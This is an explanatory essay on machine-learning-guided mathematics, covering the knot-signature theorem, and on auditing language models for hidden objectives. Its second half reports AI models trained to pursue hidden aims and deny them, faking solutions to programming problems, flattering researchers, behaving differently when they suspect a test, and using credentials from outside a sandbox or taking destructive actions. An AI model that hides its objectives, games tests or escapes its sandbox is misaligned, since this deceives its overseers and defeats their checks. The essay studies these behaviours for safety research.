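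Three inputs stood out, and all three describe a tube around the knot. The meridian is a loop on the tube's surface that goes once around the tube, and the longitude is a loop that runs once along it. Cutting the surface along both loops and laying it flat gives a parallelogram. The first input, λ, is the length of the side that comes from the longitude. The other side is a complex number μ, and its real and imaginary parts are the other two inputs. The real part is how far the parallelogram leans, and the imaginary part is its height.

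Gradients can be unreliable, as the tests with known answers showed, so the researchers trained a new network on these three numbers alone. It predicted the signature as accurately as the first network, which had used the full list. That was enough for the mathematicians, who wanted to learn about knots, though it doesn't show that the first network ignored the other numbers.

### The natural slope

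The relationship between the three numbers and the signature was not a straight line. The mathematicians found that it became one when they combined the numbers into a new quantity, the natural slope of a knot K:

slope(K) = Re(λ/μ) = λ Re(μ) / |μ|²

Re means the real part, and |μ| is the length of the side μ. The slope measures how far the parallelogram is from being a rectangle, and is zero for a rectangle. On the tube, someone who leaves a meridian at right angles and walks straight ahead will eventually return to it, usually at a different point. They will have travelled one longitude minus some number of meridians, and that number is the slope.

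The signature is roughly half the slope. Davies, Juhász and colleagues (2021), in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots*, give the measurements for two knots:

| Knot | λ | μ | Slope | Half the slope | Signature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6₁ (stevedore knot) | 3.93 | 0.72 + 1.02i | 1.83 | 0.91 | 0 |
| 12a52 | 27.72 | −1.28 + 0.51i | −18.61 | −9.30 | −8 |

Rounding half the slope to the nearest even number gives the right signature for the first knot and is off by two for the second. Over the whole test set, a linear model using only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the original network.

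### A conjecture that failed

The mathematicians first conjectured that the gap between twice the signature and the slope is limited by the knot's volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂

Here σ(K) is the signature, vol(K) is the volume of the space around the knot, and c₁ and c₂ are constants that must be the same for every hyperbolic knot. Several large datasets supported the conjecture. To look for counterexamples, the team then generated about 36,000 unusual knots by joining the ends of braids. Some of these knots violated the conjecture.

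The paper with the proof explains why volume isn't enough. Giving q full twists to three neighbouring strands of a suitable knot, all running in the same direction, changes the slope by −9q and twice the signature by −8q, each up to an error that stays bounded as q grows. The gap between them therefore grows by about one per twist. The volume also stays bounded, so after enough twists the gap exceeds any bound that depends only on volume. With four strands, both quantities change by about −16q and the problem disappears, so it could easily go unnoticed in a dataset with few heavily twisted bundles that have an odd number of strands.

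The corrected statement, which the mathematicians proved, is that some constant c satisfies the following for every hyperbolic knot:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c · vol(K) / inj(K)³

The new term, inj(K), is the injectivity radius, which is the radius of the largest ball that fits in the narrowest part of the space outside the tube without running into itself. Twisting three strands repeatedly shrinks this radius, so the right-hand side can grow along with the gap. For most knots the radius is not very small. The computed examples show that c must be at least 0.23392, and the team conjectures that 0.3 is enough.

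The proof starts by dividing the space outside the tube into tetrahedra, whose number is limited by vol(K)/inj(K)³. From these tetrahedra, the mathematicians build a surface that has the knot as its edge and whose complexity is limited in the same way. They choose it to meet the tube along a curve that matches n, the even number closest to the slope. An older theorem by Gordon and Litherland then gives the signature as n/2 plus a correction calculated from the surface. The correction is small when the surface is simple, so the signature must be close to half the slope.

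### Why a faulty attribution could not have made the theorem false

The proof does not use the network or its attributions. If the attribution had highlighted the wrong inputs, the mathematicians might have wasted months or missed the theorem, but only a mistake in the proof could have led them to a false theorem. A proof is also a more complete check than a laboratory experiment. This one establishes the inequality for infinitely many knots, while the CRISPR edits that confirmed BPNet's predictions tested one region of mouse DNA.

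The project also shows why patterns in data need proof. In a scatter plot, the signature and the real part of μ appeared to always have the same sign when the signature was large enough compared with the square root of the volume. The mathematicians disproved this by twisting two strands of a knot in one direction and three strands in the other. If q is large, 17q twists of the pair and −8q of the triple give a slope of about −68q + 72q = 4q and a signature of about −34q + 32q = −2q. Davies and colleagues now conjecture only that the signs match for almost all large knots.

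The theorem doesn't show what the network computed, however. The network may have calculated something like the natural slope, or a rough approximation that works on typical knots. Nobody had to find out which, because the theorem would be true either way.

### Was the network necessary?

In *Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), the computer scientist Ernest Davis argues that the network did much less than press coverage suggested. He divides the project into 11 steps and finds that machine learning contributed to only two, which together showed that three inputs largely predict the signature. People chose the candidate invariants, invented the slope, looked for counterexamples and wrote the proof.

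Davis also doubts that the task needed a neural network. Networks do best with many inputs and very complicated patterns, as in photographs. This task had about a dozen inputs, only three of which mattered, and millions of examples. He thinks conventional statistics or a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, would have suited it better. He objects to the phrase "guiding intuition" as well, because intuition means a sense of why something is true and the network provided only a list of useful inputs. He doesn't dispute the theorem or the team's account of their work, and he says he is not an expert in the mathematics.

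Some evidence supports him. The mathematicians write in their paper that initial scatter plots showed a strong and surprising correlation between the signature and the real part of μ. Elsewhere in the paper, they credit machine learning with this observation, so it is unclear how much they would have noticed from the plots alone.

*KAN* (2024) showed that a much smaller model could also predict the signature. It introduced Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which have an adjustable curve on each link instead of a single weight. One with about 200 adjustable numbers was correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 78% for DeepMind's network, which had about 300,000. The smaller network's better score suggests that the other invariants contain information about the signature that the slope doesn't.

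But Davis did not run the simpler analysis he recommends, and its simplest version, checking the inputs one at a time, would have found the lean of the parallelogram (the real part of μ) but missed its length (λ). A knot's mirror image has the same λ but the opposite signature and the opposite real part of μ. In a random sample, a knot and its mirror image are equally likely, so λ by itself has no correlation with the signature. A support vector machine could have found both the lean and the length, since it considers the inputs together.

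The argument that the network mattered is mainly historical. According to DeepMind (2021), existing theory had not suggested the link between geometry and the signature. Mathematicians could have plotted these invariants years earlier, but nobody had reported the pattern. The survey *AI for Mathematics* (2026) cites the theorem as evidence that AI-guided intuition works. Davis is probably right that a large network was unnecessary, but the search for a pattern was still valuable. He agrees that advice on which features matter is "not to be sneezed at".

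He acknowledges that his statistical objection doesn't apply to the team's second problem, which concerned permutations, or ways of reordering a list. Certain pairs of permutations have both a polynomial and a graph, and a 40-year-old conjecture held that the graph alone determines the polynomial. Patterns in the graphs are hard for people to see because some have more than 360,000 nodes. An attribution showed that the network relied unusually often on edges that stand for swaps with the first or last item, even though the input did not label the edges. This led the mathematicians to a way of splitting each graph into two parts, and they proved a formula that gives the polynomial from one particular split. They conjectured that any split of this kind would work, which, if true, would settle the original conjecture. *PatternMiner* (Zeng, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI has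 since resolved that conjecture.

### How lecturers teach the method now

Two sets of lectures from 2026 present the knot project as a procedure for students to follow. In *Lectures on AI for Mathematics*, Chen and Jiang (2026) teach it in four steps: turn the hunch into a prediction task, train a network, find the important inputs, and form a conjecture to prove. They warn that training data may leave out important kinds of knot, that importance scores are indirect evidence, and that only a proof can turn a correlation into a theorem.

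In *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence*, Halverson (2026) advises physicists to "always try the simple thing first", which Davis would agree with. Linear models and decision trees often match deep networks on structured mathematical data, and people can read them directly. Halverson's example is a logistic regression that suggested a conjecture about when a certain symmetry appears in a family of string theory models. He and his colleagues then proved the conjecture. He also writes that the network in the knot project had "effectively conjectured" that the slope is about twice the signature. This overstates the network's role, because the slope did not exist as a concept until the mathematicians defined it.

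Halverson's list of tools also includes methods that turn a trained model into a formula. With a Kolmogorov–Arnold network, a researcher can plot the curve on each link and replace it with a familiar function of nearly the same shape, such as a square or a logarithm. For the signature, *KAN* reports such a formula, which uses only λ and the real part of μ and is right 77.8% of the time. The natural slope is only slightly more accurate, but it also describes a path on the tube, and the mathematicians used that path to work out which surface to build in the proof. A formula chosen for its fit may not help with a proof in this way.

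Researchers have also used the knot data to check the original attribution. *CVKAN* (2025), which adapts Kolmogorov-Arnold networks to complex numbers, again ranked μ and λ as the most relevant inputs. Cutting the inputs to three lowered accuracy by 2.8 percentage points. *Singularity Formation* (2026) describes a test in which researchers trained 200 networks on all 18 variables, without specifying which one to predict, and recovered the same relationship. The attribution therefore probably didn't depend on one type of network, although everyone who ran the later tests already knew the answer.

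PatternMiner automates most of the procedure. A language model chooses a prediction task, generates examples with mathematical software, trains a small model and interprets it. The language model then states a conjecture, searches for counterexamples and attempts a proof. It also tests its interpretations on unseen data and untrained networks. Zeng and colleagues applied PatternMiner to five well-known problems in algebraic combinatorics, the field that includes the permutation conjecture, and report new theorems on four of them.

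Features from a sparse autoencoder predicted a mathematical property with an AUC of 0.9854, but random combinations of the same activations, used as a control, scored 0.9855, so the autoencoder had added nothing to the prediction. The system also needed human help to reach a general result. It kept finding separate examples that required five, six and then seven dimensions, until the researchers told it to look for a construction that would work for every size. It then found one and proved that no fixed number of dimensions is enough.

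## Auditing language models for hidden objectives

A safety auditor's hypothesis is about the network itself, unlike a theorem about knots, which is true whatever the network computed. The hypothesis is that a language model pursues an aim its developer did not intend. In practice, this means that the aim predicts the model's outputs in many situations better than the developer's stated intentions do. Conversation alone is a poor test, because the model may give normal answers in every situation the auditor tries and deny the aim when asked.

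Training can give a language model aims that its developers did not intend. After the model learns to continue text, developers use reinforcement learning, which scores the model's answers and makes high-scoring answers more likely. The scores often come from a reward model, a second network trained to predict people's ratings. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, for example, the language model may learn to write long answers instead of good ones.

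### A blind audit of a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic planted an aim of this kind in a language model so that they would know the right answer, much as others had pasted hospital tags onto X-rays (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). They trained the model on invented documents about 52 supposed quirks of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit most of these quirks and not to reveal the aim. The model also exploited quirks that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general aim of producing whatever reward models supposedly favour, and not just a list of habits.

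Four teams who knew nothing about a language model's planted objective had three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data all succeeded. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed.

The successful teams combined several methods. Prompting can reveal odd habits, such as adding chocolate to unsuitable recipes, but not what the habits have in common. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes how teams identified the objective by using sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features, and inspecting which features were active. The teams could then search the training data to find the documents that described the quirks.

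The game can't show how much the autoencoders contributed, because three teams had both the weights and the data while the fourth had neither. The training documents also made the task easier than a real audit, since a developer whose model has learned an objective by accident is unlikely to find thousands of documents that describe it.

### Repeating the audit with an AI agent

A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) replaced the people with an AI agent and ran more than 11,000 audits.

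Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available language model, each to show one of 14 behaviours. One version favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. Another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and a third writes programs that fake the solution to an impossible problem. Half the models learned their behaviour from 3,000 example conversations, mixed with as many ordinary ones. The other half learned it from 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which the model had shown the behaviour. The researchers then trained every model not to admit the behaviour, using a weaker method for half and a stronger one for the rest.

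The agent, based on Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model, and in most audits it had one extra tool. It ended each audit with ten guesses, and the audit counted as a success if any of them matched the planted behaviour. This standard is generous, because a developer would still have to find out which guess was right.

| Extra tool | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Many raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
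| Many simulated messages from users | 53.2% |
| Many answers with a fixed opening | 51.6% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Activations shifted towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to the model's internals. Each uses a second language model to write a varied batch of inputs, and without that second model the same techniques did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that use internals helped only on some models. They raised average success from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against admissions, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit on any group of models.

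In one case, though, an autoencoder clearly helped. The model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when a conversation turned to specific laws. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 audits by chatting alone and in 8 of 16 with the autoencoder. Features for AI governance and criticism of government led it to ask about AI policy. The agent did better still with activation oracles, the language models that describe activations, succeeding in 14 of 16 audits, and with many answers that began with a fixed opening, succeeding in 15.

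A tool can also produce good evidence that the auditor fails to use. In a model that faked solutions to programming problems, the autoencoder found features for the format of programming contests, but the agent kept asking generic questions about puzzles. Shifting the activations towards honesty made the audits worse, because the models often admitted to faults they didn't have and the agent followed these false leads. A more capable agent, or a person, might do better with the same evidence, so AuditBench measures the tool and auditor together. Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between the evidence tools produce and what agents do with it to narrow as agents improve.

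### The same behaviour, trained in different ways

Some of the 56 models were much harder to audit than others. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group and 22.2% on the hardest. This could be partly because some models showed their behaviour more often.

In July 2026, Szablewski and colleagues published a study of 61 models that controls for this. The models are small, with about a billion weights each, and the behaviours are harmless: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, and a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. The researchers used seven training methods to plant each behaviour and adjusted the training until, with few exceptions, the models in a family showed it about equally often. They then tried to detect the behaviour from the models' internals, using prompts unrelated to it.

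Success still varied widely with the training method. In six of the seven methods, the researchers gave a finished model extra training on the behaviour, as most such studies do. In the seventh, they worked the behaviour into one stage of the model's original training, which is closer to how an unintended behaviour would arise. Activation oracles identified the behaviour about 41% of the time on average across the trained models, but only about 11% of the time in models trained with the seventh method. Changing the order of the training examples made little difference, so the variation isn't just due to chance in a single training run.

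No simple correction would make the easy tests realistic. Adding unrelated data to the extra training, which should make the behaviour harder to detect, lowered the oracles' accuracy in two comparisons, raised it in two and left it about the same in four. The ranking of the training methods also depended on the behaviour, the tool and the base model. Szablewski and colleagues left sparse autoencoders out of the main results because they found so little signal from them.

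The tools generally worked best when they could compare the model with a copy from before it had the behaviour. An outside auditor often has no such copy. A developer can use earlier versions saved during training, but those may already have an unintended behaviour.

### What this means for behaviour nobody planted

Auditors probably find planted behaviours more often than they would find behaviours that arise by accident. Researchers who plant a behaviour usually train on a concentrated set of examples, which changes a small and recognisable part of the model's activations. An accidental behaviour may come from weak pressures spread throughout training. The auditor in a planted test also knows there is something to find and can stop after finding it, whereas a model outside such a test may have no hidden aim, or several.

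However, the results don't show that unplanted behaviour is undetectable. The harmless habits in the 61 models are narrow, and the researchers deliberately tested for them on unrelated prompts. An aim that affected a model's behaviour in many situations might leave more evidence.

### Hypotheses about what changes during training

Auditors can also look for unplanted behaviour as it forms. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to play Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate and betray one another. They then looked for changes in its play over 25 rounds of training.

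Their hypotheses came from three sources:

- A language model summarised the game transcripts and proposed 14 trends.
- A sparse autoencoder supplied individual features that became more or less active as training went on.
- A language model grouped related features into broader hypotheses. For example, features for empires, royal titles and Napoleon became the hypothesis that the player increasingly adopts an imperial persona.

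The autoencoder came from a different language model, which processed the transcripts as text, so its features describe what the player wrote, not what the player's own network computed.

To test a hypothesis, the researchers gave three language models pairs of short passages, one from early in training and one from late, and asked which was which. The judges answered once without the hypothesis and once with it. McNemar's test compares two such sets of answers by counting only those that changed:

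χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

Here b is the number of answers that went from wrong to right with the hypothesis, and c is the number that went from right to wrong. If the hypothesis doesn't help, b and c should be about equal. If b is 15 and c is 5, the result is 100 / 20 = 5. A value above 3.84 would occur by chance less than 5% of the time, so this hypothesis passes.

| Source of hypotheses | Passed the test | Experts' average rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) |
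|---|---|---|
| Groups of features | 26 of 29 (90%) | 0.85 |
| Single features | 9 of 20 (45%) | 0.63 |
| Summaries by a language model | 3 of 14 (21%) | 0.90 |

The three experts on language models that play Diplomacy gave their highest ratings to the source that did worst in the test, which is a reason not to judge hypotheses by how helpful they seem. But the test favours features, because one passage in each pair came from a place that illustrated the hypothesis, and a persona is easier than a long-term strategy to recognise in 250 tokens (fragments of words). Pooling the judges' answers may also exaggerate the statistical significance, since the judges tended to agree when they were shown a hypothesis.

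People found the hypotheses harder to use than the language models did. In a second study, 32 volunteers sorted passages with and without the help of 18 of the hypotheses. The hypothesis about an imperial persona raised their accuracy by 35 percentage points, while one about switching to foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several of the passages contained no foreign words. Only one of the hypotheses from summaries helped.

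The method did reveal a behaviour nobody had planted. The reward included 0.02 points for each message the player sent, and the player learned to send duplicates. A second feature showed that the player had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no points. Yan and colleagues confirmed both trends by searching the transcripts for repeated text, which is better evidence than the features because it doesn't depend on the autoencoder.

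They also added ten of the hypotheses to an untrained player's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.2 to 43.7. The reported p-value of 0.006 fits 20 games per condition, but the paper describes 10 games per condition. With 10, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value of about 0.05.

### Internal evidence in system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025), which reports on testing done before the model's release, used interpretability to investigate a problem with the tests. Sonnet 4.5 behaved very well in scenarios designed to tempt it into misconduct, but it often wrote that the scenario looked like a test. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that examined the model, couldn't rule out that this awareness partly explained its low rates of deception.

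Anthropic uses the term "evaluation awareness" for signs in a model's text or activations that it classifies a situation as a test. To look for these signs in the activations, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a version of Sonnet 4.5 saved during its later training. They compared an early version of the model with the final one. On the scenarios that tempt the model, the features whose activation increased most included ones for fake or suspicious content and for machine-generated text. In one set of scenarios, they measured the features on the prompts alone, so the model's remarks about tests can't explain the increase there.

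The researchers then chose ten features and four concept vectors that might represent evaluation awareness, and shifted the model's activations in the opposite direction. They did this on 100 prompts where the unaltered model had mentioned a test more than 80% of the time and had never misbehaved.

All 14 changes made the model mention tests less often. Some also led to misconduct, at rates of up to 8 or 9%, though most were between 0 and 5%. As a control, the researchers made equally large changes along ten random features. These reduced mentions of tests less and never caused misconduct, so disturbing the network is not enough to produce the effect.

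This is good evidence that something these vectors represent helps prevent misconduct in the scenarios. It doesn't show that Sonnet 4.5 behaves well only to pass tests. Anthropic points out that recognising a test might simply lead the model to apply ethical principles, with no strategic deception. A feature for "fake or suspicious content" could also help the model recognise fraud in real life, in which case suppressing it would make the model less careful everywhere. Lee and colleagues warn of this kind of ambiguity, where changing one feature affects several behaviours and several features seem to explain the same behaviour.

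The size of the effect is uncertain too. The researchers adjusted the strength of the changes to make the effects as visible as possible, and 8 or 9% is the highest result among 14 vectors. The random control matched the strength of the features but not that of the four concept vectors. Without intervention, the features' activity predicted misconduct only weakly. Even the highest rate was below the roughly 11% of the previous model, Sonnet 4, so evaluation awareness alone probably doesn't explain the new model's improvement.

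Later cards extended this work:

- For Claude Opus 4.6, suppressing evaluation awareness modestly increased cooperation with misuse, according to the card as quoted by thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*. Anthropic offers two readings. The model may be more open to misuse in real use than in tests, or checking for a test may be part of how it recognises misuse anywhere.
- For Claude Mythos Preview, an automated system flagged training transcripts in which features for concepts such as deception were unusually active, according to the summary *Section 4b*.
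- For Claude Mythos 5, in June 2026, Anthropic reported that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, and that its activations represented these actions as transgressions at the time. It also found evaluation awareness that the model didn't always put into words.

The problem has grown since then. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (November 2026) reported that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of a test more often than any other recent Claude model. In more than 1,800 scenarios with a deliberately weakened sandbox (a closed test environment), it used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1%, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. The lower rate could reflect better behaviour, greater suspicion, or both. Anthropic says the suspicion makes the model's real-world behaviour harder to predict,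 and cites interpretability as one of several kinds of evidence it relies on.

An outside critique, *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, argues that the card underestimates evaluation awareness. It also objects that the models that judged Opus 4.8 came largely from the same family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions.

### Whether interpretability can detect deception

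Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues for using interpretability as a safety check in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A model that had learned to deceive could pass behavioural tests, so he wants something like a brain scan that would still reveal the problem. He hopes that interpretability will reliably detect most problems in models by 2027, and he cites the blind audit, in which some teams used interpretability effectively.

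An interpretability team at Google DeepMind had just become less hopeful about sparse autoencoders, one of the main tools. In *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025), Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts. A simple probe on the raw activations worked almost perfectly, even on kinds of prompt missing from its training data. Probes that used only a sparse autoencoder's features did worse, especially on the new kinds of prompt. The team decided to give autoencoders a lower priority.

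This result is about a property the researchers could already name and illustrate with labelled examples, whereas nobody was looking for the duplicate diary entries. But it is evidence against the idea that their features capture everything important in the activations, and an audit for deception works only if they capture nearly everything important.

Neel Nanda, who leads that team, argues in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025) that no current approach will give high confidence that an advanced model is safe. Interpretability tools leave part of a network's activity unexplained, and that part could include deception. He still wants developers to use these tools as one of several layers of defence, because they may fail in different cases than behavioural tests do.

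Amodei is right that behavioural tests can miss things, and the work on Sonnet 4.5 shows that internal evidence can reveal some of what they miss. The evidence so far supports Nanda's view on the reliability of internal tools. AuditBench and the study of 61 models both found that these tools often miss behaviours that researchers had deliberately put in the models.

### Why a finding is stronger evidence than a clean result

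Suppose auditors examine 1,000 models, 100 of which have a hidden objective. Suppose also that they detect 22% of those 100, about the average success rate on the hardest group in AuditBench, and wrongly flag 1% of the other 900, even after follow-up tests. They would flag 22 models correctly and nine wrongly. A flagged model would then have a 22 / 31 = 71% chance of having a hidden objective, up from 10% before the audit. An unflagged model would still have a 78 / 969 = 8% chance. If the auditors detected 51% of hidden objectives, as on the easiest group, the chance for an unflagged model would still be about 5%.

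Follow-up tests keep false alarms rare. A finding is specific, so auditors can try to refute it with new scenarios, an intervention or a search of the transcripts. An audit that finds no problem doesn't suggest any particular test. How informative that result is depends on the audit's chance of finding a real problem, and nobody knows that chance for behaviour that arose by accident.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment across all situations is very unlikely. It bases this on a clean audit, experience with earlier models, models deliberately trained to be misaligned, and the details of the training process. One limitation it states is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

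In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 raised the estimated risk of catastrophic harm caused by misalignment from "very low" to "low" because models had misbehaved in a series of incidents during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, kept the estimate at "low".
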